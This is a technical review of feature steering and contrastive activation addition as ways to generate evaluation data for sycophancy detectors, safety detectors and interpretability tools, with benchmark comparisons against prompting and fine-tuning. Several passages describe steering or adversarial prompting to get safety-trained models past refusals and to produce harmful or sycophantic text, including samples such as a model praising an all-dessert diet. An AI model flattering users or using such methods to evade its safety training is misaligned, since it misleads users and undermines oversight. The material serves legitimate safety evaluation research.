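# Using feature-steered language models to generate test data for interpretability and safety evaluations

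## What feature steering is and how its output becomes test data

Feature steering controls what a large language model writes by changing its internal activations while it runs. A researcher picks a concept, finds the pattern of activations associated with it, and adds more of that pattern at each step of generation. The prompt and trained weights stay the same, but the text might become more flattering, for example, or fill with references to a bridge.

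The bridge example comes from a real commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) found millions of features in the model and showed that turning one of them up or down changed its behaviour in recognisable ways. Researchers had already steered smaller models, but large-scale feature steering starts with this work. Asked "what is your physical form?", the ordinary model would reply along the lines of "I have no physical form, I am an AI model". Anthropic reports that with the Golden Gate Bridge feature amplified, the model replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and brought up the bridge in answer to almost any other question. The public could try the steered model for 24 hours in a research demo, described in Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024).

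A steered model can also produce text with a chosen property, and some researchers now use such text as evaluation material. This is most appealing when the property is rare. As Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, safety training makes harmful and dishonest replies scarce, so the people who build detectors for them run short of examples. A team that needs several hundred sycophantic replies, in which an assistant tells users what they want to hear instead of what is true, can generate them with a steered model. Whether those replies make a good test depends partly on how steering works.

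### The residual stream and its directions

Most current language models are transformers, which write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads from the vector at a position, computes a result and adds it back to the vector. This running total is called the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, uses the scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text and starts again.

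Information passes between layers only through the residual stream, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. Steering works because an experimenter can add a vector to the stream at a middle layer, and the later layers process it just as they process the output of an earlier layer. The effect also builds up over a reply, because the model computes each new token from text that includes the steered tokens before it.

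The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers in an activation. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent concepts as such directions. On this view, the further an activation extends along the "flattery" direction, the more strongly it represents flattery. A space this large has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, which would explain how one model can represent millions of concepts.

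A feature is a direction in a model's activations that tracks or produces a recognisable concept or trait. The concept a feature tracks can differ from the one it produces. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business competition but, when amplified, pushes the output towards war. The concept a feature produces is the one that matters for generating test data. Some traits have no clean direction. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

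### Two sources of steering vectors

A steering vector is the direction that the experimenter adds, and there are two main ways to get one.

One is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE: a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For an activation x it computes

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

where each d is a feature's direction, each f says how active that feature is at this token, and b is a constant. Training rewards the SAE for reconstructing x accurately and penalises it for using many features at once, so almost all the f's are zero. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average fewer than 300 were active on any token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves a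 good deal that the dictionary missed. The features arrive without names. Researchers work out what each one stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, and then steer with it to see whether the guess holds up.

The other source is contrastive pairs, and here the researcher names the behaviour in advance. A contrastive pair is two texts, one showing a property and one not. The standard recipe comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Each of their pairs repeats the same multiple-choice question and ends in a different answer letter, one for the behaviour and one for its opposite. The steering vector is the mean difference in activations at that letter:

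v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, answer with the behaviour) − a(question, answer without it)]

Whatever the two texts in a pair share cancels out, and averaging over hundreds of varied pairs removes much of the noise. But any unintended difference that is consistent across the pairs stays in the vector. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) ends both texts in each pair with the same answer token to keep differences of wording out of a sycophancy vector.

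Neither SAE features nor contrastive examples are clearly the better source of steering vectors. Templeton and colleagues took seven features that steered well and built a contrastive vector for each from the one or two examples that had helped them find the feature. Two of the vectors steered about as well as the feature, and five, including the one for sycophancy, did not work. But one or two examples is very few for this method, as they acknowledge, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) finds no clear advantage for SAE steering in comparable settings in its more recent overview.

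### Adding the vector

With a vector v in hand, the intervention is one line of arithmetic, which the experimenter applies to the residual stream h at one or more layers while the model generates:

h′ = h + αv

The multiplier α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the text away from the property. If α is too small, steering has no effect, and if it is too large, the model produces nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

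Steering strengths from different papers are hard to compare because their units differ. Panickssery and colleagues multiply a mean-difference vector whose length they standardise across behaviours. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) scales an SAE direction by the highest activation observed for that feature, so α = 1 matches that maximum. Templeton and colleagues use the same unit but "clamp" the feature, fixing its activation at a value c whatever the text. If the feature's own activation at a token is f, clamping adds (c − f) times its direction. The amount added therefore varies from token to token, and reduces to the simple formula where f = 0.

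Panickssery and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B, "I think we should only eat dessert for all meals. What do you think?" When they added the sycophancy vector at layer 13 with a multiplier of 2, the model began its reply with "I think that's a great idea!" and praised the fun of skipping proper cooking. With a multiplier of −2, it politely declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar, calories and fat.

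### What people do with the text

The generator is the model that writes the data, and the tested system is the model, agent, detector or interpretability tool evaluated on that data. A test can use steered text in three ways.

A steered model's output can be the input to the tested system, and the test records that system's response. The model might play an impatient customer in conversation with a service agent, or supply flattering replies to a judge model (a language model that scores text in place of a human) to see whether flattery earns higher scores.

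Steered text can also provide labelled examples for a detector. Deshpande and colleagues took training sets for safety detectors, replaced the real examples of bad behaviour with steered ones, and tested the resulting detectors on real replies. The steered examples are labelled by how they were generated, so a reply produced with a sycophancy vector counts as sycophantic. Faults in the steered data could only weaken the detector, because the final test used real replies, whereas in a benchmark built from steered text the same faults would distort the score.

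The third use depends on knowing what inside the model caused the text. Interpretability tools produce claims about what features do, but ordinary text comes with no known right answers for checking them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues supply a known answer by amplifying a feature, generating text, and doing the same with two other features picked at random. A judge model sees all three sets of text and a tool's description of the original feature, and picks the set the description fits. The experimenters know the right answer because they chose which feature to amplify for each set.

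In all these cases the experimenter can keep the text and discard the steered activations. The tested system then computes its own activations from the text. Some tests need recorded activations, however, because the tested system is a probe, a small classifier that detects a property directly from a model's activations. Using the steered activations for such a test is risky. Steering adds αv to every activation at the steered layer, so a probe that measures along v gives a reading α‖v‖² higher than it otherwise would, regardless of the text. The added vector may also lie partly outside the space of the model's normal activations. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) separates the part of a steering vector inside that space from the part outside it, and tries to minimise the components that could make the output incoherent. It is safer to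 run the finished text through the unsteered model and record the activations from that pass, though the text itself may still be odd.

Steering the tested system uses the same arithmetic as steering the generator, but it is a different practice. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) adds a sycophancy vector around layer 20 of the model under test to simulate varying degrees of internal sycophancy and see how safeguards hold up. Panickssery and colleagues suggest something similar for red-teaming, reasoning that a behaviour triggered by a small internal change may also appear in deployment. Such experiments measure an altered model. Steering only the generator leaves the tested system running exactly as it would in use, so the doubts are about the generated data instead.

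### What valid test data must satisfy

Validity is how well a score on the test data measures the property the test is named after. For steered data, it depends on whether the property is present, little else has changed, the items resemble the cases they stand for, and the labels are right. For example, the team from earlier might collect 500 questions in which a user states a false belief. A steered model would answer them all, and the team would label those replies sycophantic. The same model would answer them again without steering, and the team would label those replies honest. The 1,000 replies would become a benchmark for sycophancy detectors.

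Many of the 500 items may lack the property. Braun, reviewing earlier work, notes that steering that succeeds on average can have no effect on some samples and the opposite effect on others. Sycophancy looks like a difficult case. When Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B with a multiplier of 1, the average probability of the corrigible answer (accepting changes from its developers, for instance) rose from 0.57 to 0.83 on multiple-choice questions, but that of the sycophantic answer fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60. In free-form replies from the 7B model, GPT-4's average rating for sycophancy more than doubled, from 0.58 to 1.26, but stayed near the bottom of a scale that runs to 10. The dessert reply, a vivid example produced at twice that strength, is therefore a poor guide to the typical item.

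Steered text may also show the wrong property. "Sycophancy" covers several behaviors, and the feature that Templeton and colleagues amplified is one for sycophantic praise. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* instead uses contrastive pairs in which one answer endorses a user's false belief and the other corrects it. A generator steered with the praise feature could compliment the user and then correct the mistake, so its output would lack the failure that the benchmark is supposed to detect.

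Even when every reply is sycophantic in the right sense, steering may have changed something else. Deshpande and colleagues found that as steering strength rose, replies mostly got shorter in a 7-billion-parameter model and longer in a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family. If the team's 500 sycophantic replies are all noticeably short, a detector can do well by counting words. Length is then an artifact, a by-product of how the data were made that a tested system can react to instead of the intended property. The team could steer the honest replies with a negative strength so that both halves go through the same process, but this has its own side effects. Panickssery and colleagues found that subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the average probability of the right answer on general-knowledge questions from 0.63 to 0.58, while adding it left the figure at 0.64. They consider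 such effects minor, but a similar drop would make the "honest" half slightly less competent as well as less sycophantic.

Test replies must also resemble real cases. A reply can be sycophantic and well written yet unlike anything a deployed assistant produces. Claude's default reply corrected a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses", but with the praise feature at five times its natural maximum, Claude fawned over the user. Templeton and colleagues call the steered reply over-the-top. The feature's strongest natural examples suggest why, since they are theatrical too, with toasts to Emperor Nero and bows to "your Czarness". Real sycophancy in an assistant can be as subtle as leaving out an objection. A detector could catch all 500 theatrical replies and miss most of the subtle ones, and its benchmark score would not reflect the misses. This problem is distribution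 shift, a systematic difference between the test data and the natural cases they represent. Reducing the steering strength brings the replies closer to natural ones, but more of them are then not sycophantic at all.

If the team labels replies by the steering setting alone, that last problem produces wrong labels. Suppose 100 of the 500 steered replies are in fact honest. A perfect detector would not flag those 100, so it would appear to miss a fifth of the sycophancy. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, would be about 0.9 instead of 1, because it could do no better than chance at ranking the mislabelled replies above the correctly labelled honest ones. The unsteered half of the benchmark has errors too, because models are sometimes sycophantic without steering. The 0.63 for Llama 2 13B was measured with no steering, so "unsteered" is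 weak evidence for "honest". Having a judge model relabel all 1,000 replies would catch many of these mistakes but add some of its own, since a judge's scores can shift with the wording of its instructions. A test of an interpretability tool avoids part of this problem because its label is the identity of the amplified feature, which is correct even when the feature has had no visible effect on the text. But in that case the judge has nothing to compare the tool's description with, so a good description can fail the test.

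## When to steer instead of prompting, fine-tuning or collecting natural examples

A team that wants 500 sycophantic replies can search for real ones, prompt a model to write them, fine-tune a model to write them by default, or steer a model. In two large comparisons, prompting worked better than nearly every kind of steering. But both comparisons used small models and mostly harmless concepts, whereas people usually consider steering when they need text that a model has been trained not to write.

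### What each source of test cases costs

Natural examples carry no traces of a generation method, so they make the best test data when a team can find enough of them. But the team has to search a large volume of ordinary conversations and label what it finds, and the search takes longer as safety training improves.

Prompting takes the least setup because it needs only a description of the property, with no examples or training. It also works on models that a team can reach only through an API. Its main weakness is that a safety-trained model may refuse. Getting past a refusal takes adversarial prompting, a manual or automated search for wording that gets the model to comply.

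Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the property, usually with a separate training run for each property. *Steerable by Design* (2026) instead tests fine-tuning one model on many concepts, each with a written steering instruction. The training data also includes 137,001 ordinary replies so that the model still answers normally when no concept is given. This trains the model to follow such instructions, but like prompting and standard fine-tuning, the method has no strength setting.

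Steering is appealing partly because a team can adjust its strength, α. They can generate answers to the same question at five values of α and see at which value a detector starts to flag sycophancy. A prompt can ask for "slight" or "extreme" flattery, but that control is rough. Steering also gives the model no request to refuse, because the sycophancy comes from the vector and the prompt stays harmless.

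Steering can also work from few examples. Deshpande and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a handful of contrastive pairs gave an effective vector. Their own experiments used 128 pairs to compute each vector and 200 more examples for tuning, or 456 examples in all. Half of those show the bad behaviour, and a team with 228 real cases would already have a modest test set. The team could have another model write the pairs instead, but if a prompt can produce the positive examples, it can probably produce the test items too. SAE features avoid this problem because training an SAE requires no examples of any particular property, but they did poorly in both comparisons.

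### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared these methods on 500 concepts, using Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The concepts came from the published feature labels of GemmaScope, a collection of SAEs for those models. The 144 training examples for each concept, half with the concept and half without, cost less than one cent in total.

For the prompting method, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the researchers placed it before the user's question. For the SAE method, they amplified the feature whose label had supplied the concept. They tested each method on ten general instructions per concept, with replies of up to 128 tokens. If a method had a strength setting, they tried 14 values, used five of the test instructions to choose the best value for each concept, and reported the score on the other five.

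A judge model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (C), how closely it related to the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

with a score of 0 if any part is 0. A reply rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. A fluent reply that is full of the concept but ignores the question gets 0, where an ordinary average would give it 1.33. That severity suits test data, since a strong score on one part cannot rescue a useless item.

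| Method | What it does | Mean overall score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds a written instruction | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains small edits to the activations | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains all the weights (2B model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains a small add-on to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains a single steering direction | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | Subtracts average activations, much like the contrastive-pair recipe | 0.239 |
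| SAE | Amplifies the labelled feature | 0.165 |

Prompting scored about 0.7 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while the SAE method stayed below 0.2 on both. Wu and colleagues partly attribute the SAE method's low scores to the feature labels, which were generated automatically and tend towards individual words over abstract ideas. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also criticises the benchmark for relying on these labels, arguing that its concepts should have come from explicit definitions of behaviour. The labels may also describe what activates a feature rather than what it produces, as with the business-competition feature. When Wu and colleagues instead picked the feature that best detected the concept in the training examples, the score was slightly lower still, at 0.157, so a feature that detects a concept well may not be good at producing it.

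For safety tests, a bigger limitation is that most of these concepts are harmless. A model is unlikely to refuse a request to mention the Golden Gate Bridge. AxBench is therefore good evidence that prompting is better than steering for getting a topic into a reply, but only weak evidence about how to get a safety-trained model to deceive someone. Results are mixed for harmful or dishonest text used to train detectors. Deshpande and colleagues found that the best steered data beat prompted data on three of four concepts, but only 41 of their 136 steering set-ups beat prompted data.

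Newer steering methods have also narrowed the gap with prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found in *Steer Like the LLM* that a steering prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, while popular steering methods do not. They trained their method, PSR, to imitate a prompt by setting the steering strength at each token, and it compares favourably with prompting on AxBench and on steering towards a persona. But PSR learns from a prompt that works, so it may help little where the model refuses the prompt.

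### SteerScope

A method can do well on AxBench and still damage the model in ways that its three scores miss. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces SteerScope, which tests 23 methods on 500 concepts with 15 metrics, using the same two Gemma 2 models. One metric is concept expression, scored from 0 to 2 as in AxBench. Eleven cover side effects, including lost relevance and fluency, wrong answers in mathematics, social bias and compliance with harmful requests. The other three measure how well the effect survives a change of language, a smaller training set or a different sample of training examples.

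For each of the eleven side effects, Yang and colleagues divide the drop from the unsteered model's score by the metric's range. They average the results to get the composite side effect, so 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points.

Every activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had a larger composite side effect. A-PSR, the all-layer version of PSR, expressed the concept more strongly, with a gain of 1.30 points on the larger model, but had a composite side effect of 0.12. A team that needs a stronger effect than a prompt can give might accept the larger side effect.

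Not all eleven side effects matter for test data. If a generator only has to write sycophantic replies, a drop in its mathematics score may be harmless. Yang and colleagues tested a million random weightings of the metrics. When all weightings were equally likely, in more than 99.8% of them no method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, that share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. A team with narrow needs should therefore look at the individual metrics.

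Relevance and fluency matter for almost any test set. The table gives average changes on the 9-billion-parameter model for 50 concepts, each on a two-point scale. The first number is for English prompts, and the second is the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts at the same steering strength.

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
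| Prompting | 1.08 / 1.08 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.04 / 0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 / 1.42 | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.10 / 0.05 |
| LoRA | 0.82 / 0.99 | 0.19 / 0.51 | 0.11 / 0.15 |
| DiffMean | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.14 / 0.20 |
| SAE, labelled feature | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.30 / 0.44 | 0.23 / 0.27 |
| SAE, best detecting feature | 0.19 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.35 | 0.15 / 0.18 |

With English prompts, amplifying the labelled SAE feature reduced relevance and fluency each by more than it increased concept expression. The steering strength used had the best overall score, so a higher or lower one would not have helped.

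Changing the language left the concept mostly intact but made the replies less relevant. On the smaller model, it roughly doubled the relevance and fluency lost when steering with the labelled SAE feature. A team that picks a strength on one set of prompts and then generates its test items from another could easily miss this drop in quality, because the concept would still be present. Yang and colleagues changed only the language, so moving from single questions to long conversations might have different effects.

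SteerScope also found that the number of examples steering needs depends on the method. DiffMean kept much of its effect with a small training set, but its effect was weak even with more data. A-PSR was much stronger but needed more data. HyperSteer, which uses a second network to produce steering vectors from written descriptions, had a fairly strong effect and needed little data, but it requires first training that network on many concepts.

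### What small, older generators leave open

Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and even the larger of the two models is small by current standards, so it is hard to tell which method would work better with a newer and larger generator. Prompting's AxBench score jumps between the two sizes, which suggests that prompting benefits as models get better at following instructions. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports that prompting stops improving at the 9-billion-parameter model, while trained steering vectors continue to benefit from more capable models. Deshpande and colleagues found the reverse for steering in a different model family, where a 7-billion-parameter model produced better steered text than the 32-billion-parameter one. Stronger safety training could also make prompting less useful for generating harmful text, but neither AxBench nor SteerScope measures that.

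Even with perfect steering, a 2-billion-parameter model writes less skilfully than a current assistant, so a detector that catches the small model's flattery may miss the assistant's. Most of the judged replies were also no longer than 128 tokens, far shorter than a typical agent transcript. Deshpande and colleagues generated 256 tokens per reply because some failures appear only in longer text.

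### Using features without steering

SAE features can guide data generation without changing the generator's activations. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to find what a dataset lacks and to check new items written to fill the gaps. The method is called FAC Synthesis, after Feature Activation Coverage, the measure it is meant to raise.

The researchers start with a small seed dataset and a larger "anchor" collection of texts from the same task. They run both through a language model with an SAE attached. A feature counts as active in a text if its highest activation at any token exceeds a threshold δ. A language model then reads the passages that activate each feature most strongly and judges whether the feature is relevant to the task. Coverage is a simple ratio:

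FAC = (relevant features active anywhere in the dataset) / (relevant features active anywhere in the anchor collection)

If the anchor collection activates 200 relevant features and the dataset activates 150 of them, coverage is 0.75 and 50 features are missing.

For each missing feature, Li and colleagues prompt a generator with the feature's description and score the candidates with the SAE. They pick one text that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, and put both into a second prompt as examples. The generator writes new candidates, the SAE filter removes any below the threshold, and the highest-ranked ones join the dataset. The method uses these contrastive pairs only in the generator's prompt, without subtracting their activations or adding a vector.

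In the toxicity experiment, one feature was active on questions about robbing banks and burgling houses. The generator wrote a new query about what to steal from a rich neighbour's house. The relevance check excluded another feature that was active on the word "According".

The researchers trained toxicity detectors on the resulting data and measured AUPRC, a detection score that accounts for how rare positive cases are. The detectors scored 63%, compared with 39% for the baseline, 50% for the full human-annotated dataset and 59% for the best competing synthesis method. Across datasets, coverage and AUPRC had a correlation of 0.95.

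These results are impressive for training data, but a test set has other requirements. One text is enough to cover a feature, so a dataset can have full coverage and still contain far too many examples of burglary and far too few of fraud. Keeping the texts with the highest activations may favour blatant cases. The filter also discards any real instance that the feature fails to detect, which would inflate the score of a tested system that relies on the same SAE.

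Li and colleagues' own theory shows why matching features is not enough. They bound the distance between the natural texts P and the generated texts Q:

distance(P, Q) ≤ √(½ (KL(features of P ‖ features of Q) + ε))

The KL term measures how much the two sets differ in their feature activations. The ε term measures how much the texts differ once their features match, and it can stay large because many different texts activate the same features. Li and colleagues try to reduce it by including real passages in the prompt. Anyone building a test set would still need to compare the generated items with natural ones.

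Refusals also remain a problem because the generator is still following a prompt. The toxicity items were users' questions, which a safety-trained model will probably write more readily than harmful answers.

### Which method to choose

A team that can collect a few hundred natural examples should use them as the test set. If it can collect only a few dozen, they are still worth setting aside to compare with generated items.

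If natural examples are too scarce, prompting should come next. Prompting a capable model for 50 items and reading them takes an afternoon. If the items are varied and convincing, the evidence from AxBench and SteerScope gives little reason to steer. If they are good but the team suspects gaps, it can check their feature coverage, provided it has a suitable SAE and a broad enough anchor collection.

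Steering makes most sense when a prompted model refuses to produce the property the test data needs, or produces it only weakly. It also suits tests that need the same property at several strengths. Steering is also useful for testing interpretability tools, because those tests examine what a particular feature does, and a prompt cannot isolate that feature. All these uses require access to the model's activations and time to check for side effects. If the team has contrastive examples, the benchmark results support using a trained vector rather than an SAE feature chosen by its label.

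Fine-tuning suits a team that needs many test items showing one property at one intensity and already has good examples to train on. AxBench used 72 positive examples per concept. A fine-tuned generator might copy the quirks of its training examples, so they need as much scrutiny as the test items.

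## Choosing the feature and the steering strength

A team that has decided to steer has to choose a direction and how much of it to add. Searching the published labels of SAE features for the desired property and amplifying the matches often fails, because labels describe what activates a feature, not what it makes the model write. The right strength depends on the feature, the layer and the prompt, so a team can rarely copy it from someone else's work.

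### What a label leaves out

A language model usually writes each feature's label from passages in which the feature is active. Labeling doesn't involve amplifying the feature, so the label is only a guess about what steering with the feature will do.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated Anthropic's main demonstrations on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. A layer 18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" behaved as hoped. It was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it changed the model's completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

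A feature in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". Suppressing it in a sentence about a funeral made the model use words like "casket" instead of "coffin". Features in layers 6 and 19 have the same label, but all three affect the output differently. Another feature, supposedly for drinks such as wine and coffee, was active after "cup of" even when the next word was "poison", but not on "coffee" by itself. More than 150 features across the model mention coffee in their labels, so searching the labels does not narrow the choice much.

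Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so they show that labels can mislead but not how often. Coffee is also an easy case, since anyone can see whether a text is about it. A misleading label for sycophancy would be harder to catch.

### Input features and output features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) separate features that mainly detect something in the input from features that mainly affect the output. Their test uses the logit lens, which takes a vector from earlier in the model and converts it into a score for every token, as the model's final step does. They apply it to a feature's direction and keep the 20 tokens that the direction would promote most if it reached the output unchanged.

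The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature heavily. They then find the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions and calculate

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

output score = P(with the feature amplified) − P(without)

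If amplifying a feature makes the model assign 80% probability to "hair", the feature scores about 0.8. Computing the score takes about one pass through the model per feature and requires no examples of the concept.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B had an input score of 0.82, because it was active on the word "primary", but an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering had no relevant effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a readable sentence about a girl with "her hair a mess", while a higher strength produced "hair hair hair".

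Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. Features in the first half of each model mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third showed the reverse pattern, and those in between had low scores of both kinds. Few features scored high on both, and some of those steered the model oddly. For example, one whose top token was "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

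About 60% of the features had output scores below 0.01. Removing them raised the average number of listed tokens in a 20-token continuation by about 0.4, from a baseline between 0.5 and 0.6. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference.

The researchers also report a two- to threefold improvement on AxBench, but that compares their filtered results with the scores Wu and colleagues published. Their own unfiltered runs scored higher than the published ones, and filtering raised those scores from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of the larger model and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Prompting scored about 1.07. The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose feature failed the test, so filtering doesn't help a team that needs one of those concepts. The output score is best used to rule features out with little computation.

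It is also better suited to topics than to traits. A text about hair will probably contain the word "hair", but a sycophantic reply can begin with almost any word. A safety test may need features from the middle of the model, where both scores are low. Templeton and colleagues found their sycophantic praise feature in a middle layer, and Ronge and colleagues found that steering worked best there. A strict threshold could discard such features and keep ones that work by repeating keywords, which a detector could learn to count. For a trait, it is safer to generate a few short replies with each candidate feature and read them.

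### Whether interpretable SAEs steer better

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering. If they are, a team could simply choose the most interpretable SAE. The researchers trained 90 SAEs, covering three small models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a judge model describe a feature from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. They measured steering by sampling 100 features from each SAE and scoring them with AxBench.

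The SAEs' rankings by interpretability and by steering performance had a Kendall correlation of 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical order. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs would also steer better about 65% of the time, so interpretability is a weak guide to steering performance. The study compared whole SAEs, so we can't tell from it which feature within an SAE will work.

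Wang and colleagues propose a way to select individual features. They measure how much amplifying a feature changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens:

C = −(1/k) × (sum of log p over the k most likely tokens)

They then favour the features that change C most, in either direction. The table gives the AxBench scores, out of 2, with and without selection.

| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
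|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

These figures may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried several groups of high-ranking features and kept the best group for each SAE. The more interpretable SAEs gained no more from the selection than the others. The measure also doesn't account for which tokens become more likely, so a feature that merely disrupts the model's output could rank highly. Like the output score, it can shorten a list of candidates, but someone still has to check that the text shows the right property.

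### What contrastive vectors offer instead

Building a steering vector from contrastive pairs removes the need for labels. But the vector still comes from activations recorded while the model reads text, so the team has to test how it affects what the model writes.

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested contrastive vectors on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each set about one behaviour, at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength, it measured how much higher the model's raw score was for the answer showing the behaviour than for the other answer. It defines steerability as the slope of this difference against steering strength. A negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

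Some behaviours had a clearly positive average slope, while others barely responded. The slope also varied widely between questions about the same behaviour, and for several behaviours the vector steered the model in the wrong direction on almost half the questions. A vector with a good average slope can therefore still produce many mislabelled items in a test set.

Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. The researchers had balanced how often the behaviour was answer A or B, but some vectors still worked better when it was one particular letter. The corrigibility vector, for example, worked better when the corrigible answer was B. Free-form replies have no lettered answers, so success on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence that a vector will produce good test data.

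In the two models that Tan and colleagues compared, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, steerability depended more on the behaviour than on the model. Published results for the same behaviour in another model may therefore be a useful first hint. The steering vectors also worked reasonably well when the researchers changed the prompt, but they worked better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is awkward for safety data, because the purpose of steering there is to make the model do something it normally would not.

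Braun found two signs that steering tends to be unreliable, and a team can check for both before generating anything. The first is that the differences in activations within each contrastive pair point in many directions, so their average describes few of them well. The second is that the positive and negative examples overlap along the steering direction. Braun tested both signs on 36 multiple-choice datasets with Llama 2 7B, so they may predict free-form results less well.

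Rewriting the prompts around the examples may not fix a bad vector. Braun tried seven types of prompt and got vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Targeting a narrower behaviour might help more. Tan and colleagues suggest that some behaviours are hard to steer because the model represents them as several separate ones. A team whose sycophancy pairs give inconsistent directions could build one vector for flattery and another for endorsing false beliefs.

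### How strength relates to the size of activations

A steering coefficient means little until it is compared with the size of the activations it changes. The relative strength is

r = |α| × ‖v‖ / ‖h‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector and ‖h‖ is the length of the activation. At r = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation. Activations differ in length between layers and models, and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) recommends setting r instead of α for this reason. The same α could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another.

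Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is a convenient example because the length of its activations roughly equals the layer number, according to measurements in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to recreate Golden Gate Claude with an open model. The table assumes activation lengths of 15 at layer 15 and 30 at layer 30, and a steering vector of length 1.

| α | r at layer 15 | Original signal left at layer 15 | r at layer 30 |
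|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 99.5% | 0.05 |
| 7.5 | 0.5 | 89% | 0.25 |
| 15 | 1 | 71% | 0.5 |
| 48 | 3.2 | 30% | 1.6 |

The third column matters because each layer in a Llama model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it. Adding a long vector therefore shrinks everything else in the layer's input. If the vector is perpendicular to the original activation, the original shrinks to 1/√(1 + r²) of its former size.

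This helps to explain why both extremes fail. At r = 0.1, later layers receive almost the same input as before, so the most likely next token usually stays the same. At r = 3.2, the steering vector overwhelms the information about the prompt and the text so far. The vector is the same at every position, so the model probably favours the same few tokens at every step. Once a token has appeared several times, the repetition makes it even more likely.

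Output quality can collapse quickly as steering strength increases. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports steering Qwen3.5-27B at its first 16 layers on 313 prompts. All 313 replies were coherent at a strength of 1, but only 63 were coherent at a strength of 3 and only 4 at a strength of 5.

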